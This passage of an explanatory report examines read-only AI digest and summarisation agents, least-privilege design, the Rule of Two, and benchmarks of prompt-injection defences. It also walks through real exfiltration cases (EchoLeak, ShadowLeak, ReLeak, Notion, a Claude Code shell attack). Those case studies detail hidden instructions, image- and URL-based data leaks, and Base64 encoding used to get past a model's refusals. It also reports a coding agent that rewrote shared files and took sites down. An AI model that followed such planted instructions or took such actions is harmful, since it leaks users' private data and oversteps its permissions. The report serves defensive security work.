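# Read-only AI agents that retrieve and summarise: what their limited privileges prevent and which risks remain

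## What a read-only digest agent is and how it works

A digest agent is an AI system that fetches emails, web pages or documents and summarises them. It has no tools for sending, editing, buying or running anything. People use digest agents to keep up with more text than they have time to read, such as a crowded inbox or a stack of trade newsletters. The summary, or digest, normally goes to the user. When it goes to another AI agent that has tools for acting, the summarising system is called a reader agent and the agent that receives the summary is called the main agent.

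"Read-only" describes the agent's privileges, meaning what the surrounding software lets it do or see, whatever the model decides. A language model produces only text. An assistant sends an email only when ordinary program code finds a request for a "send" function in that text and carries it out. The developer of a digest agent has connected no such function, but the agent can still fetch content.

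A read-only digest agent barely counts as an agent by the usual definitions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, requires an agent to take in its surroundings, keep track of them over several turns, plan and carry out actions, and modify its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A digest agent takes in a great deal and may plan a little, such as which links to open, but it modifies nothing. The reader agent is harder to classify because its digest is a message to another agent, which could count as modifying its environment.

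### The pipeline, and who controls each step

Sean Campbell, who teaches business at George Fox University, receives 30 to 40 newsletters a week and built an agent on Anthropic's Claude model to read them. He published its full instructions in *I Built an AI Agent That Reads Everything*, so its stages are easy to follow.

A schedule or an event can trigger a run. Campbell uses a schedule, so the user decides when the agent runs. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can also start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, with an optional filter on sender or subject. The sender then decides when the agent runs and can make it run often, since OpenAI allows these tasks up to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across a user's account.

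Next, Campbell's agent lists every message in one mail folder for a chosen period, seven days by default, and fetches each message in full, because the links are in the bodies. Then it follows those links. Campbell had first tried plain summaries of the newsletters and found them worthless, since a newsletter is already a summary, so the instructions now send the agent to the release notes behind a product launch and to the study behind a headline. Following links improves the digest, but it also lets a newsletter's author choose which web pages the agent opens. Anyone who writes to the folder also supplies text that the agent reads, even though the user chose the folder. Campbell counts a defined source list among the stable parts of the design, but when the agent follows links, the list only determines where it starts reading.

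Nearly everything the agent retrieves is untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone other than the user or the operator (whoever runs the system) could have created. Anyone who knows the address of an ordinary inbox can send such content to it.

Ordinary code then converts the material to text. Emails and web pages arrive as HTML, the markup that tells a browser what to display and how, and attachments arrive as PDFs or slides. The developer writes the converter, but outside authors write the material it converts. The resulting text can differ from what a person would see on screen. A converter may keep words that the author set in white on a white background, and it may drop the logo, the layout or the full sender address, which people use to judge whether a message is genuine.

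In the fourth step, the software assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the user's preferences and the converted documents, and the model writes the digest. This step is mostly selection. Campbell's agent discards promotional filler, sorts the remaining items into six fixed categories, adds a line to each on why it matters, and opens the digest with three to five pieces that deserve a full reading. The digest should take about five minutes to read. Campbell and the developer control the rules, but outsiders write the text the rules are applied to. For example, one rule marks any story that several sources carry, on the theory that such overlap usually shows the story matters, but the newsletters' writers determine how many sources carry it.

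In the last step, delivery, the digest appears in a chat window, an email or an app panel, or a program receives it as a file or a field. The model wrote the digest from its prompt, so everyone whose text went into that prompt has had some influence on it. The software that displays the digest may also turn parts of the text into live links or images. Campbell has the agent cite a source for each item so that the user can go back to the original, and checks the brief against its sources every few weeks.

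### Products in late 2026

The large companies all offer something like this, though mostly inside products that can also act. OpenAI's version was Pulse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), at launch ChatGPT did research overnight, using the user's past chats and, if the user opted in, Gmail and Google Calendar, and presented the results as cards the next day. OpenAI has since retired Pulse, announcing the decision on 17 June 2026 according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* told users to schedule a daily briefing instead.

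Those scheduled tasks have wider privileges. Connected apps can read information or take actions, depending on the permissions that the user or a workplace administrator has granted. OpenAI says that an action that sends a message or changes outside data "may require approval", in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. A morning briefing built this way is a read-only digest agent only if its permissions limit it to reading.

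Google's CC has changed even more. The original, which Google released as an experiment in December 2025, read Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emailed the user a briefing called "Your Day Ahead". According to Google Labs' *CC*, it could send emails only to the user, and would still reply privately if the user added it to a thread. It was not quite read-only, since it also prepared email drafts and, on request, created calendar events that listed only the user. Google later turned the briefing into a separate feature and gave the name CC to a new product, which Shane (2026) announced in September in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*. The new CC has its own Google account, with which up to six family members can share emails and files. It sees less than the original did, since it cannot search their individual inboxes, according to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for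 families and groups*. But it can do more, including filling in registration forms and filing paperwork after asking permission.

The briefing continues as Daily Brief in Google's Gemini app. Google introduced it in May 2026 and made it free in the United States on 8 September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). Gemini generates it once each morning from Gmail, Calendar and the user's earlier chats with Gemini, and users can open a pop-up that shows where an item came from. According to Google's *Daily Brief*, users can also draft replies, set reminders and schedule events directly from the brief. Because the user starts each of these actions, Daily Brief comes close to the strict definition, but the buttons for them are right beside the summary.

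Thread summaries in mail programs are narrower. Gmail summarises one conversation at a time. For tasks with a due date, it also suggests reminders that the user sets with a click. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* warns that Gemini features may suggest inaccurate information. Gmail's summaries became free for personal accounts in the United States in January 2026 and have since begun to reach free accounts worldwide, according to Android Authority. In Outlook, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot scans a thread for its key points and can summarise attached PDF, Word and PowerPoint files. Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook* adds that the summary may include numbered citations that lead to the email behind each point.

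Neither mail program is still limited to summaries. Since April 2026, Microsoft has been letting Copilot act on the inbox and calendar through its Frontier program. Shrivastava's *Copilot can now draft emails in Outlook, manage calendar with your prompts* lists drafting follow-ups, creating mail rules and rescheduling meetings. In November, Microsoft previewed a briefing called Today, which reads email, calendar and chats to identify priorities, according to Touil's *Microsoft Today* (2026). OpenAI's Dots is even further from a digest agent. It works on its own virtual computer and can book tables and order groceries, as RTTNews reported in *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Anyone who wants a strictly read-only agent has to check its permissions, because a product's name and morning summary reveal little about them.

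### Why a model can mistake content for instructions

Most of the security problem comes from the fourth step, where the model receives its instructions and the outside documents together. Write *s* for the operator's instructions, *u* for the user's request and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ for the retrieved documents. The software joins them into one long sequence,

*x* = *s* + *u* + *d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ,

where "+" means placing one text after another. The model then produces the digest one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the whole of *x* and on the tokens already written. Nothing in that calculation has a separate slot for text that may inform the output but may not direct it. Developers do put markers around each document and label it as data, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. They also train models to give more weight to the operator and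 the user. Training of this kind makes it less likely that a command inside *d*₇ takes effect, and it doesn't bring the likelihood to zero.

Database programmers once had a similar problem, since a visitor could type a command into a web form and have the database execute it. They solved it by sending the query's structure separately from the visitor's values, so that the database fixes the command before it processes the values. Current language models have no equally strict way to separate instructions from data.

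The software also cannot delete every sentence that looks like a command, because a good digest has to report a request such as "Send me the March figures by noon" as something the user should do. The model must interpret requests in the documents well enough to pass them on without carrying them out.

Campbell's agent shows how small the difference between instructions and retrieved text can be. Before each run, it reads a log of past corrections, which override its other instructions. One entry is a rule that products with only a waiting list get a single line at most, and a newsletter could contain a sentence worded the same way. Both would reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and only their position and labelling would show that the first came from the user and the second from a stranger. Campbell reports no such attack, and a good model would usually tell the two apart, but the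 design depends on the model doing so every time.

Indirect prompt injection deliberately exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in content that a model will process, so that the model follows them instead of its task. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, the familiar attack was direct, with a person typing into a chatbot to try to override its developer's rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves outside material, an attacker can leave instructions in that material without any access to the chat. They demonstrated this against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and against test applications they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The harms they listed included data theft and messages that spread from one system to the next.

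### The attacker, and a running example

The attacker considered from here on can reach the agent only by writing content it will read. They can send emails, publish a web page or comment on someone else's, and test the wording on a similar product beforehand. They cannot log in to the user's accounts, change the agent's instructions, alter the model or see the digest. Chu describes stronger attackers, such as a compromised agent inside a company's network of agents and a malicious tool provider that hides instructions in its tools' descriptions. Those attacks require far more than sending an email, which any stranger can do.

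For example, an accounts clerk might have a digest agent that reads 40 new emails and five web sources each morning and writes a one-page digest of 20 items. In one of the emails, an attacker claims that a supplier's bank details have changed.

The attacker has written one of the 45 sources. If each item draws on a single source, 25 of the 45 get no item, so the email must first be selected for the digest. It should be selected easily, because a change of bank details is short, concrete and calls for a response, which is what a digest is supposed to pick out. The agent cannot pay an invoice or edit the supplier's record, which is the reason for withholding such tools. The attack could still leak data, mislead the clerk or pass instructions to another system.

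Data can leak because the attacker's email sits in the same sequence as the other 39, which may hold invoices, salaries or contract terms. If the email contains hidden instructions, and fetching pages or displaying the digest sends text to an outside address, that text can include private material even though the agent has no "send" tool.

An attacker can give the reader a false belief without tricking the model. An accurate summary of a fraudulent email might read "Supplier's bank details have changed", and a clerk, who can make payments even though the agent can't, updates the record and sends the next payment to the attacker. A filter that examines only the text can't detect this fraud, because the false notice can match a true one word for word. Chu's view that input and output filters are enough for a plain language model, which takes one text and returns another, is therefore too optimistic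 for a digest agent.

An attacker's instructions can reach another system when a program receives the digest, whether or not the clerk receives it too. Suppose the company feeds the digest to a payments assistant that can edit supplier records. If a sentence from the attacker's email survives the summarising, it reaches an assistant that has the tools to carry it out, and it arrives as output from the company's own software.

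## What removing the power to act prevents

Taking tools away from an agent limits what it can do once an attacker has hijacked its model, but does not make the model harder to hijack. An instruction hidden in the attacker's email to the clerk is about as likely to change the model's output whether or not the developer has connected a "send" function. But if the hijacked model outputs a request to send an email, software with no code for sending cannot carry it out.

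The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Chu treats it as the basic design guideline for agents and adds that permissions should narrow or lapse once the task ends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies the rule to injections in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It says an injection that does limited damage in a tightly confined agent could leak data or alter systems in one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

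### Expected loss with four sets of tools

Let *p* be the chance that one malicious email hijacks the model, *T* the set of tools the agent holds, and *H*(*T*) the cost of the worst thing a hijacked agent can do with those tools. The expected loss from a hijack by that email is then at most

*L*(*T*) = *p* × *H*(*T*).

The formula gives an upper limit because a hijacked agent will often do something less harmful than the worst it could do. Adding a tool can raise *H*(*T*) but cannot lower it. The table applies the formula to the clerk's agent, and each row includes the tools from the row above. The costs are invented, and *p* is 1 in 1,000 throughout.

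| Tools | Worst thing a hijacked agent can do | Assumed cost | Expected loss per malicious email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise only (ordinary code fetches the emails and five fixed web sources) | Put a false statement in the digest that leads the clerk to pay one invoice to the attacker | $20,000 | $20 |
| Plus web fetch (the model chooses which pages to open) | Pass the morning's private emails to the attacker's website | $100,000 | $100 |
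| Plus send email | Write to every customer from the clerk's real address, giving the attacker's bank details | $500,000 | $500 |
| Plus shell (the model can run commands on the clerk's computer) | Copy stored passwords, install software and destroy files | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |

Going from the last row to the first cuts the expected loss by a factor of 250. To get the same reduction from a better model alone, the developer would have to lower the chance of a hijack to 1 in 250,000, and would have trouble showing that it was that low. An attacker can also keep trying. If each email had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking the agent, 1,000 emails would give a 63% chance of at least one hijack, but the hijacked agent would still lack any tool the developer had removed.

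The formula simplifies in a few ways. *p* depends slightly on the tools, since an agent that follows links reads more pages by strangers and may encounter more injections. *H*(*T*) depends on what the agent can see as well as what it can do. The $100,000 in the second row assumes an accounts inbox, and an agent that reads only newsletters has very little to leak. The first row also leaves out the loss from an accurate summary of a false notice. That loss can occur without a hijack, so lowering *p* doesn't reduce it.

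### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few developers will estimate costs like these, so two rules of thumb have become popular. The first comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal private data, or "exfiltrate" it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison advises anyone who combines tools to avoid having all three at once.

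Willison also listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. In the formula, these fixes lowered *H*(*T*) and left *p* roughly unchanged.

The clerk's digest agent necessarily has access to private data and untrusted content. It may also be able to communicate externally, because Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. The summarise-only agent therefore avoids the trifecta only if the digest has no live links or remote images. The agent in the second row has all three capabilities even though it is read-only. Willison (2026) makes the same point about the web-fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude, which can bring in hostile instructions and send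 data out in the addresses it opens.

The second rule comes from Meta, which built on Willison's idea and on a similar policy for Google's Chromium browser. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk, which also follows from the expected-loss argument.

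Meta's rule also covers an agent's ability to "change state", which the trifecta leaves out. Suppose the clerk's agent could delete emails but could not send anything out. The trifecta would be incomplete, but an attacker's email could still get the agent to delete the real supplier's warning about a fraud. Deleting an email changes state, so under Meta's rule this agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

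Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, which reads an inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them, and the developer can stop this by removing any one property. Without [A], the bot reads only emails from trusted senders. Without [B], it runs somewhere with no sensitive data. Without [C], it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to approve each draft.

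A digest agent for an inbox has to be the last of these, [A] and [B] without [C]. Dropping [A] by trusting only certain senders would defeat much of its purpose, and mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, a commentary on Meta's post, asks how anyone is supposed to separate spam from private emails in the same inbox. An agent that reads only public newsletters and the open web can drop [B] instead of [C]. It can then follow links as freely as Campbell's does, because it would have almost nothing worth stealing if hijacked.

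Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It can begin on the open web with no access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. The clerk's agent could read its web sources first, give up its ability to communicate, and then open the inbox. A hidden instruction from a web page would still be in the prompt when the agent read the emails, but the agent could no longer send them out.

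### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison welcomed Meta's rule, mainly because it covers damage as well as theft, but soon objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when the agent has no private data. For example, if an agent reads web comments and updates a company's public price list, a planted comment could make it publish false prices even though it has no access to secrets.

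Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without [B] can therefore freely write to and communicate with systems, but only ones that don't matter to the user's security, such as a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply. The price list now counts as a sensitive system, so the agent that edits it has all three properties. However, a developer has to recognise this beforehand, and could easily decide that [B] does not apply to a page anyone can read. Willison's objection does not affect an ordinary digest agent, which lacks [C].

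Memory is a more awkward case for digest agents. The mbgsec commentary says that Meta probably did not mean "change state" to include an agent's own internal state, but argues that this state should matter for agents that keep a permanent scratch pad. The session limit makes this important. If a malicious email on Monday can add a note that the agent reads on Tuesday, an attacker can influence a session in which the email no longer appears. A log of corrections like Campbell's is safe from this if only the user can add to it. If the model can add to it, the agent has a write tool, and a strict definition of read-only should probably account for that.

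Meta says that its rule supplements least privilege and does not cover every risk. For instance, the rule leaves out the agent's own mistakes and "lower consequence" results of an injection, such as misinformation in the response. That label fits a chatbot getting a film's release date wrong, but misinformation could lead the clerk to pay a criminal. Misinformation is also the main thing a hijacked summarise-only agent can still produce.

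### Where to enforce the limit

A limit on an agent is a limit on its privileges only if something outside the model enforces it. For an email digest, the mail provider, the developer's code and the network can each enforce limits. The mail provider issues the agent a credential, usually an access token, with a scope that defines what the agent may do. If the scope covers only reading, the provider's server rejects any request to send. The developer's code runs only the functions on its tool list when the model calls them. Network rules determine which addresses programs on the machine can contact. For the clerk's agent, these might be the mail provider, the five web sources and the company that hosts the model.

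The tool list, the network rules and the token's scope each have gaps that the others cover. Leaving web fetch off the tool list achieves little if the agent has a shell, because a shell command can also fetch a page. Network rules that allow a connection to the mail provider don't prevent the agent from sending email through it, so the token's scope has to. If the token allows everything, a short tool list prevents the agent from sending email only until a developer adds a function that can.

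Writing "never send email" in the prompt enforces nothing, because the model may give the instruction too little weight or misunderstand it, even without an attacker. *The real AI security issue* (Scripting News, 2026) is a developer's account of letting Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, maintain web applications. In mid-August the agent rewrote files in a public folder that all the developer's projects relied on, and the sites went down. The developer believes the model can "hallucinate" about its limits and conclude that something is allowed when it is not. This is one person's diagnosis, reached partly with the help of the same model, but the agent did have the access it needed to take the sites down.

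*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tests whether models use broad privileges sensibly under attack, with 500 attack cases per model and setting. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's request more than 90% of the time when they decided on each tool call as they went along. Planning first made most of the models less vulnerable. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they are better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly recommends limits on tools and actions that cannot be overridden by manipulating the agent's context.

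The strictest version of least privilege grants a permission when a task needs it and revokes it immediately afterwards, and the Forum notes that this fits poorly with recurring jobs. For a morning digest, for example, either the clerk signs in before each run or the agent keeps a valid token overnight. Keeping the token overnight is easier to accept if it can only read one folder.

### An email agent in a box

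Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, describes a working version of these limits in *Agentic Email* (2026). Fowler had heard of senior people giving agents access to their whole email accounts, so that the agents could ignore some messages and answer others without asking. One person Fowler spoke to was more cautious, and gave an agent read-only access to the emails and no connection to the internet. The agent can draft replies and suggest other actions only by writing them to a text file that a person reviews. The file is plain text because HTML could hide instructions from the reviewer.

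This box removes external communication, leaving two parts of the trifecta. Fowler worries especially about password resets, since many websites send a reset link by email. An attacker could request a reset on the victim's account and get a fully connected agent to forward the link. The boxed agent could still read the link, and might include it in a digest, but could not send it to the attacker.

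In exchange, the user gives up automatic replies and the handling of meeting requests. The agent also can't open links, which Campbell found necessary for a useful newsletter digest. The user has to read and send the drafts by hand, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Fowler calls the arrangement far less capable than a full email agent and says it does not remove all risk. A false claim in an email could still end up in a draft, and the reviewer might approve it. The account is also second-hand and includes no test of how well the restrictions work, so benchmarks provide better evidence for removing tools.

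### Tests of agents with fewer tools

The best-known early result is in *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced simulated workplaces for testing injections. An agent might have to pay a bill or summarise calendar appointments while reading content that contains an attacker's text. The tests included 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task with an attack. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

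One of the defences was a tool filter. Before the agent read any untrusted content, the model chose the tools that the user's task required, and the software withheld the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails would have only the function for reading them. With this filter, attacks on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time. Without defences, attacks on the same model succeeded between 44.8% and 47.7% of the time in a separate test of the attack's wording, excluding versions that got the user's or model's name wrong. The attacks in the two tests may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but the reduction is clearly large.

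The filter worked because many of the user tasks needed only read access, while the attacks needed write access. Attacks succeeded less often because a hijacked agent often lacked the tool to carry them out. GPT-4o was no better at recognising injections with the filter on. A digest agent in effect has this filter permanently on, except that the developer, not the model, chooses the tools.

The filter failed when the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, as in 17% of the test cases, and when the agent could not know in advance which tools it would need. *AgentDojo* also describes a risk in long sessions, where an injection could tell the agent to wait until a later task brings the right tool. A digest agent avoids this risk if no later task ever adds a tool. But it is fully exposed to another weakness the paper lists. Isolating tools does not help when the attacker only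 wants to change the agent's answer, for example with a hotel listing that tells the model to recommend that hotel every time.

These results are from 2024, and the attacks were fixed texts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks against ten defences and five models. A language model writes an injection, is told only whether it succeeded, then guesses what the defence might be and writes a new version. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected text, blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks against the same defence and agent succeeded 28.0% of the time.

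Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini close to zero, but the adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent. Progent restricts the tool calls an agent can make and does not depend on recognising the injection. GPT-4o-mini is old and fairly weak, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products, but the results suggest that limiting tools works better than filtering text.

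Ma and colleagues also found that attacks were much more successful when the user didn't specify an action and let the content determine it. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" is one such request. Restricting tool calls requires a clear account of what the agent is supposed to do. A digest agent has one because its job is the same every morning, but a general assistant that has to handle any request is much harder to restrict in advance.

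A short tool list does not control how the agent uses those tools. *ToolFence* (2026) calls one version of this problem "within-tool hijacking", in which the agent calls a permitted tool but the attacker chooses the argument, the value passed to the tool. For a digest agent with web fetch, that value is the address to open. Meta's rule suggests a remedy for a travel assistant that would also suit the clerk's agent, which is to let it open addresses from trusted sources but not ones it has put together itself.

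### A request for a summary that ran an attacker's code

When the agent has a shell, the same kind of request can lead to an attacker's code running on the computer. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, this happened in August 2026, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a website he had prepared. The agent's usual tool for reading pages did not work on the site, so the agent used shell commands and downloaded an archive. It refused to run a program from the archive and wrote its own to decode the files. When the agent ran its own program, the program loaded a malicious file from the archive, and the attacker's code ran.

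Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each and had success rates of 60% to 80%, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The agent was running in Auto Mode, where a classifier reviews tool calls so the user doesn't have to approve them. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command (Willison, 2026).

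Anthropic had made Auto Mode the default on several plans that month. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Auto Mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human reviewers blocked 13.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried 720 injections on Claude models in Auto Mode, and none succeeded. Anthropic said that the mode reduces risk without eliminating it, but one employee wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison quoted the remark with some doubt.

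Anthropic told Rehberger that the system was working as designed. According to *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and explained that Auto Mode is a convenience for assessing risk automatically and does not guarantee protection against sophisticated injections or attacks made up of steps that each look harmless. That is a reasonable description of a classifier, but it means that users who give Claude Code a shell need some other limit. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting the network, and keeping passwords and home directories out of reach.

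A commenter called hyperpape questioned whether this was prompt injection, since the model never followed an instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment causes the harm. On that reading, Rehberger's success is compatible with the 720 failures, because Trajectory Labs was testing for something else. It also means a perfect defence against injected instructions would not have stopped the attack.

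Removing the shell would have prevented this, whichever of the two names we use for it. A summarise-only agent would have failed to read the page and had no other way to reach it. At worst, its summary would have described a page it had never read.

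## How private data can still leak

To read a web page, an agent has to send a request that includes the page's address. The website usually records this address, which can hold almost any text after the site's name. If an attacker gets the agent to request a page on the attacker's own site with a salary figure in the address, the attacker can read the figure in the site's log, even if the page is blank. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) calls this "URL-based data exfiltration" and points out that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background.

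Taking web fetch away from the agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program that displays the digest can make requests too.

### From planted text to the attacker's server

If the model follows hidden instructions in the attacker's email to the clerk and copies an invoice total from one of the other 39 emails, that total can leak through a page request, a search query, an image or a link.

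Private data can leak through a page request when the model generates a request for a page on the attacker's site and includes the copied text in the address. The developer's code sends the request as it would for any other page. The attacker receives the text while the agent is still running, even if the clerk never opens the digest.

A search query normally goes to a search company, which can see any private words in it, but the attacker cannot. However, some search tools also open web addresses. Willison (2025) describes how Abi Raghuram used such a tool to get data out of Notion 3.0, an app for notes and documents. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for Notion's agent to collect clients' names and revenues, write them into a web address and "search" for it. The user only had to ask for a summary of the PDF. Willison suggested that Notion stop its search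 tool from accepting web addresses.

Private data can leak through an image link even if the agent has no network access. The model writes the link into the digest in Markdown, a simple markup that many chat programs turn into formatted text, and puts the private text in the link's address. When the clerk opens the digest, the program displaying it requests the image from the attacker's server, and the request contains the private text.

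A link can leak private data, but only when someone clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery. Links that are not part of an attack can also disclose data, such as OpenAI's example of a car-search link that reveals to the search service that the user lives in London.

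Some chat apps can leak private text without anyone clicking a link. When a message contains a link, they fetch the page to show a preview, and the request carries any private text in the link's address. The security firm PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent used through messaging apps, was exposed to this by default in Telegram. Willison (2024) reports Rehberger's remedy for Slack, which is to have the program that posts a message turn off its link previews. A developer who moves a digest from email to a chat channel may therefore create a new way for data to leak without changing the agent.

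### EchoLeak: an image in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found the best-documented example of the image route, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure. Copilot answers questions using an employee's work emails and files. Like a digest agent, it could read whatever the employee could open but could not send emails on its own.

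The attacker sent the employee an email. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal material. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the attacker had worded the email as a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no sign that an outsider had influenced it.

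Copilot then wrote the private data into a web address. Microsoft removed external links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a form of Markdown that puts the address at the end of the text, like a footnote. The employee would still have had to click a link in this form, so the attacker used the same form for an image, which the employee's browser would load automatically.

The browser could load material only from sites listed in its content security policy. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages was. The image's address therefore pointed to Teams and included an address on the attacker's site with the private data in it. Teams then requested that address, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee would have seen at most something like a broken image.

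Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and completed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

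Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, but Rehberger reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft responded that May with a content security policy that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images. Two years later, EchoLeak got past the same type of defence through a service that Microsoft had allowed.

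### ShadowLeak: a page request from ChatGPT's deep research

ChatGPT's deep research mode reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. With Gmail connected, it is similar to the clerk's agent with web fetch added. *ShadowLeak*, from the security firm Radware, describes how the firm's researchers used an email to make deep research leak an employee's name and address.

The attacker's email appeared to be about a restructuring. It contained instructions, which could be hidden in tiny or white text, telling the agent to find the employee's details elsewhere in the inbox, add them to the address of a supposed staff lookup page, and open that page. When the user later asked for research on that day's emails, the agent read the attacker's email and a genuine one from human resources. It then opened the page, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

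Radware's early attempts failed. The model refused direct requests to send personal data outside, and when an address seemed suspicious, it searched for the address instead of opening it. The researchers then named the browsing tool in the email and told the agent to keep trying if the tool failed. Finally, they told it to encode the personal data in Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols, on the pretext that this would keep the data secure. Radware believes this worked because the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. If so, checking addresses for names or other recognisable data is a weak defence, because the model can encode the data first.

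Radware says the final method worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints much of the same email and says it worked 50% of the time with the same request from the user. Radware had several versions of the email and published only one, which may explain the difference. Even at the lower rate, an attacker can try again by sending another email.

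In EchoLeak, the user's browser sent the request that leaked the data, so an employer might have detected it. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the request, so it would not have appeared on the user's screen or in the employer's network monitoring. Radware also found no restriction on which sites the agent could open, although ChatGPT already restricted which image addresses it would load.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. As with EchoLeak, the evidence comes from a researchers' demonstration, not a known theft.

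### ReLeak: Copilot again in 2026

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, this time used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each leak starts with an email that the employee doesn't have to open, and Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of them.

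One leak (CVE-2026-124115) used the image route with Bing in place of Teams. Copilot put confidential text into an image's address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server. In another (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software opened it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended. The remaining leak (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment for running Python programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way around the block.

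Only the image leak would threaten a strictly read-only agent. The others required tools for creating files or running code, so removing those tools would have prevented them.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The Bing route stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Cato knew of no affected customers.

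Bing may already have been a weak point. *SearchLeak* (Taler, June 2026) described an attack by the security firm Varonis that started when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text in the link as an instruction and searched for data such as login codes and emails. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service, which suggests that the data left through Bing in this attack too.

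### How much data fits in a request

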